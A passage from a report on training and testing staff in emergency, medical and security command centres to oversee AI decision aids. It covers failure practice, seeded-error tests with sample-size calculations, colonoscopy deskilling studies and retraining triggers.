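| **3. Failure practice** | Berlin students who had seen an aid fail made fewer errors when it failed again | The best of the seven, from small, short randomised experiments |
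| **4. Independent-first judgement** | Doctors who judged heart sounds before seeing the AI's advice did no better overall | Weak |
| **5. Team drills in challenge and escalation** | The false report about a Chinese ship passed through many hands | Plausible but untested |
| **6. Override under time pressure** | Patriot crews had about a minute to decide | Plausible but untested |
| **7. Refreshers** | Patriot soldiers seldom practised long periods of monitoring | Good evidence that unused skills fade, little on how often to refresh them |

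*Augmentation or erosion?* calls a claim "demonstrated" only if a randomised or prospective study with a suitable comparison supports it. Failure practice is the only part of the programme that comes close to that standard.

### Learning the job, then the tool

Trainees should learn to do the job with the software switched off, because they cannot recognise a bad recommendation without knowing what a good one looks like. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, give similar advice to doctors who examine the gut with a camera. In a vote of specialists, 93 per cent agreed that users of AI need basic competence in the standard procedure. But the curriculum does not recommend when trainees should start using AI, because there is so little evidence.

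Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a trial that supports starting training without AI. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors, the skill that supervisors of AI need most.

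Beginners may gain the most from a tool on real cases, though, as a Norwegian trial described below found. A centre can teach trainees without the software in the classroom and still switch it on when they start taking real calls.

Staff then need a short, current record of how the tool performs in their own centre. It should list how many alerts in every 100 are true, how many emergencies the tool misses, which kinds of case it gets wrong, and where its data come from. Counts are clearer than a specificity figure, as Copenhagen's alerts show. Trainers can test this knowledge by showing staff new cases and asking whether the tool will get each one right.

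### Practising on failures

Mori and colleagues write that no study, in endoscopy or any other field, has tested training in how people interact with AI. If they count older automated aids as AI, they overlook the Berlin experiments, which are the main reason to centre the programme on practice with automation failures.

Each function of the tool needs its own practice cases, because practice with one kind of failure did little to help staff handle another. A dispatch centre would need practice cases with false alerts, emergencies that raise no alert, true alerts on calls that sound harmless and, if the tool gives confidence ratings, wrong advice with a high rating.

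Missed alerts need extra care because a trainee who overlooks one may never find out. Bahner and colleagues dealt with this by asking trainees to write down every fault they noticed and having the experimenter tell them how they had done after each 20-minute unit. An instructor who gives no feedback until a debrief at the end of the week could teach trainees that the system never misses anything.

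Independent-first judgement has a smaller role, mainly to measure unaided accuracy. It suits slow decisions, such as reviewing a face recognition match, better than decisions during an emergency call, when the alert arrives halfway through. A centre should drop it if it takes extra time and changes nothing.

### Drills for the whole shift

In a team drill, the instructor gives one junior person a reason to doubt a recommendation. The analyst might find that a target record is seven years old, or the call-taker might hear a patient breathing normally after an alert. The instructor records whether the doubt reaches the person who decides, how long it takes, and whether it changes anything. Some doubts should turn out to be mistaken, so that teams also practise hearing an objection, checking it and going ahead.

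Instructors should add time pressure only once staff can do the task calmly, and can then shorten the time available until it matches a real shift. Everyone also needs to know what each control does in each mode, since an order to make launchers ready may have caused a Patriot missile to fire by accident.

Sometimes the right response is to leave the machine alone. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Their flight manual tells them to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely. A command centre could likewise decide in advance what happens when nobody has time to check. The default might be to send help in an ambulance service and not to make an arrest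 in a police force.

No study in these cases gives a good interval for refreshers. A centre could find its own by retesting its first group of trainees after one, three and six months, then scheduling refreshers before scores usually fall.

### What each group needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of a tool's performance across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. Most front-line staff oversee single outputs. Shift supervisors also need to look for patterns across cases, because one dispatcher sees too few to notice a slow decline in the tool's performance.

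| Group | What they need to be able to do | A good practice case |
|---|---|---|
| **Operators, such as call-takers and analysts** | Judge each recommendation, and notice when an alert is missing | A true cardiac arrest alert while a relative insists that the patient is breathing |
| **Medical staff** | Check advice against the patient, and know when to ask a senior colleague | A plausible wrong dose among several sound doses that look odd |
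| **Security forces, such as police and soldiers** | Treat a match or a target as a lead, and find independent evidence | A convincing face match to someone who was elsewhere |
| **Shift supervisors** | Spot changes in errors and overrides, and protect time for checking | A month of logs in which missed emergencies slowly rise |
| **Commanders** | Ask where a finding came from, and decide which actions can wait | A well-presented report whose only source is a chatbot |

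Commanders can skip most of the practice in operating the tool, but they should attend the team drills.

### Testing staff with seeded errors

A centre can test staff by planting wrong recommendations among right ones and counting how many they catch. A handful of planted errors is too few, because someone who misses a quarter of all errors would still catch five out of five about one time in four.

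Suppose a person misses a share *m* of errors. The chance of catching all of *n* seeded errors is then:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ

To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 10 per cent, the centre needs a test that someone with a 10 per cent miss rate would pass no more than 5 per cent of the time. That person's chance of catching every error is 0.9²⁸, or 5.2 per cent, in a test with 28 errors and 4.7 per cent in a test with 29, so the test needs at least 29. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

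| To show that the miss rate is below | Errors needed if the person misses none | Errors needed if the person misses one |
|---|---|---|
| **10 per cent** | 29 | 46 |
| **5 per cent** | 59 | 93 |
| **1 per cent** | 299 | 473 |

Catching all 29 seeded errors is good evidence of skill, but a lower score is only weak evidence that someone lacks it. Someone who misses only 5 per cent of errors has just a 23 per cent chance of catching all 29, so a person who slips once should get more cases, not a reprimand. The calculation also assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to catch as real ones. A test full of obviously wrong recommendations would overstate everyone's skill.

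Real errors are too rare to replace the test. A call-taker who handles 50 calls a shift for 180 shifts a year takes 9,000 calls. If the software gives dangerously wrong advice on one call in 1,000, the call-taker meets nine such errors a year and needs more than three years to reach 29. If the centre learns what was wrong with only a third of those patients, reaching 29 known errors takes nearly ten years. By then the supplier will probably have replaced the software several times.

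### Counting rejected correct advice

A call-taker who rejects every recommendation will catch all 29 errors, so the test must also include correct recommendations. If one recommendation in five is wrong, the test will have 116 correct recommendations and 145 cases in total. At three minutes each, the cases take just over seven hours, which a centre could spread over several months.

Suppose one call-taker catches all 29 errors but rejects 58 of the 116 correct recommendations, while another catches 27 errors and rejects six correct recommendations. The first scores higher if only errors caught are counted. At these rates, over a year of 9,000 calls with nine dangerous errors, the first would let no errors through but reject about 4,500 correct recommendations. The second would reject about 465 and let through roughly one error every 19 months. Most centres would prefer the second, although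 the choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Overrides usually leave a trace in the log, but agreement can mean that staff either checked the AI's recommendation carefully or just clicked to accept it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping, and asking staff for a reason whether they agree or disagree. Giving a reason every time would slow dispatchers down, so asking them in only a sample of cases seems more practical.

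Case writers also have to be sure of the right answers. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, establishes the correct answer independently, keeps a verified copy and introduces one known change. It then compares a neutral request with one that asks for an audit. This comparison would be useful for staff too. Staff who catch errors only when told to look for them know how to check but don't do it habitually, so they need more practice under ordinary conditions.

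### Planting errors in live work

A test in which one recommendation in five is wrong will make people more suspicious than they are on a normal shift. Planting rarer errors in live work gives a more realistic result, and airports have done this for years. Their X-ray machines add images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of a small share of passengers' bags.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these planted threats, shown to 728 security officers at a European airport over four years. Officers who caught more planted threats were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. However, officers caught a larger share of the planted threats than of the real items, so their scores overstated how well they detected real ones.

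In the earlier years, when the planted threats were harder to spot, about 100 per officer were enough to compare officers roughly. For decisions that affect an individual, the researchers recommend a more reliable score, which took an average of 214 threats. These numbers are higher than 29 because comparing people who differ only slightly takes more evidence than showing that one person is below a fixed limit. A command centre could start by pooling results across staff. If 20 staff each face ten seeded errors and miss ten in total, the group's miss rate is about 5 per cent, with a likely range of roughly 2 to 9 per cent.

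The airport system is safe because a planted threat exists only on the screen. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain that a message appears if the officer does not detect the planted threat within a set time. When an officer does detect one, they examine the bag again without the false image. But Buser and colleagues warn that officers may assume a bag is safe once the machine tells them it contains no planted threat.

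Most command centres cannot copy this directly. A false cardiac arrest alert on a real call could send an ambulance away from someone who needs it, and hiding a true alert could lead to a death. Nobody should put a false target into a live strike list. Live seeding is reasonable only if the system can reveal and cancel the error before anyone acts on it, and if checking it doesn't delay a real case. A planted face in a photo search might meet these conditions if the lead cannot leave the review unit. For emergency calls and military targets, staff should practise on recorded cases or a separate copy of the system.

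Staff should know that the centre plants errors, but not when it does so. Someone might dismiss a real emergency as a test, so staff must treat every case as real until the system labels it a test.

### Doctors who worked without AI after getting used to it

Supervisors also need enough skill to do the job themselves if the software fails. A study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, suggests that regular use of AI may weaken doctors' performance when they work without it.

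Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. It was switched on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

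| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the software arrived, without AI** | 795 | 28.4 per cent |
| **Afterwards, without AI** | 648 | 22.4 per cent |
| **Afterwards, with AI** | 734 | 25.3 per cent |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer, so a lower detection rate matters to patients. Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower.

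There are several good objections to reading this as a loss of skill:

- The patients before and after were different people, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had recorded.
- The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended a screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. As Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out, the study did not report how long they spent examining each bowel.
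- Detection with AI was also lower than unaided detection had been before, although that difference was not significant after adjustment. A change in the patients or the workload could explain both falls.
- The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.
- The largest falls were at the two centres with the highest initial rates, where some decline was likely by chance.

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when working without it. If the effect is real, this explanation seems more likely than that doctors with decades of experience forgot within three months how to recognise an adenoma.

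A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors worked with AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

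| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less experienced doctors (7)** | 31.9 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 36.3 per cent |
| **Experienced doctors (6)** | 28.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. The trial could have missed a modest loss, and it relied on doctors' own estimates of size. But both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would not help a dispatcher much when the software fails mid-shift.

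### Whether to schedule work without the system

Scheduled work without the system would help staff stay in practice, because people forget how to do tasks they never do. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Unaided shifts would also prepare staff for times when the system breaks down and show whether it still improves their decisions.

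The main argument against days without AI is that people would lose the benefit of a useful tool. The Polish study also provides only weak support for such days. Its doctors did almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If reduced attention caused the fall, staff might make the most mistakes on days without the system.

The Swedish dispatchers, who also worked without advice in about half of situations, showed no loss of accuracy over nearly four years. The evidence therefore does not settle whether scheduled unaided work protects skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

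Having staff work through recorded cases without the tool, perhaps once a month, is safer than removing it from ordinary shifts and provides most of the benefit. For a random sample of slower live decisions, staff could record their own answer before seeing the tool's. The centre should also rehearse a full system failure at a quiet time, with extra people on duty. Removing the tool from ordinary shifts makes sense only if unaided scores start to fall and simulated practice does not restore them.

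### When to retrain

Training goes out of date when the tool changes. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of AI radiology devices in the United States, which found that 44.9 per cent had received a software update. Performance can also drift without an update, because patients, callers or records change. The share of correct alerts fell over time in a model that the US health service for veterans used nationally.

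| Trigger | What the centre should do |
|---|---|
| **New model version** | Run the old and new versions on the same recent cases, and let staff practise on those where they disagree |
| **New data, such as another region, camera or records system** | Measure accuracy on local cases before staff rely on the tool, then update its performance record |
| **Drift in the share of true alerts or missed cases** | Find the cause, restrict the tool if necessary, and teach staff the new error rates |
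| **Change in the screen, the alerts or the way staff work** | Repeat the relevant drills, especially if a colour or control now means something else |
| **Fall in seeded-error scores, or a rise in rejected correct advice** | Check workload first, then give targeted practice |
| **Serious incident or near miss** | Turn it into a practice case within weeks, with names removed |

Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend setting the limits for action in advance. Otherwise, a manager who sees accuracy slip from month to month can always wait for one more month of data.

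### Trainers and simulators

Trainers need recent experience of the job as well as knowledge of the software. A supplier can explain how its system works but may not know which local accents or records cause it to make errors. The centre therefore needs at least one person to study its own errors and write practice cases, and a second to check the answers, both with time set aside on the rota.

The simulator should look like the real screen, replay recorded cases and let an instructor change the tool's output. It need not be expensive. Staff can use a printed file to learn to question a target record, and a colleague can play a frightened caller. Small centres could share a library of cases, as long as each centre adds examples of its own tool's failures.

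The items in the library need regular replacement. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10 per cent of its images a year, but officers' scores still rose until the test was too easy to separate stronger officers from weaker ones. Some of the rise may have been real improvement, but officers may also have come to recognise the images.

### When training is the wrong remedy

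If staff miss errors, a centre can find out why by giving them similar cases under two conditions. In the simulator, they have plenty of time, all the relevant information and no penalty for an override. On a simulated normal shift, they have the usual workload, screens and targets. People who miss errors in both settings need training or a different job. People who catch them only in the easier setting already know enough, so their working conditions have to change.

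| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| **Most alerts are false** | Design: raise the threshold, or hide alerts for emergencies that staff have already recognised |
| **Staff cannot see where a finding came from or how old it is** | Design: show the source and date beside it |
| **Reviewers have seconds for each case** | Staffing: add people or review fewer cases |
| **Staff fear blame or have to meet a quota** | Authority: protect reasonable overrides and drop the quota |
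| **Nobody can check the output, even with enough time** | Use: restrict the tool to decisions where errors do little harm, or withdraw it |

Adding explanations to the screen, a popular design change, may not be enough. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations that highlighted parts of the image did not significantly protect them.

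*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not overcome this. A dispatcher who has to watch alerts, answer calls and direct ambulances therefore needs a colleague to take over one of those tasks.

Before sending an operator on a course, a manager should also check what happened the last time someone on that shift overrode the system. If that person was reprimanded for slowing things down, the manager needs to deal with that first.
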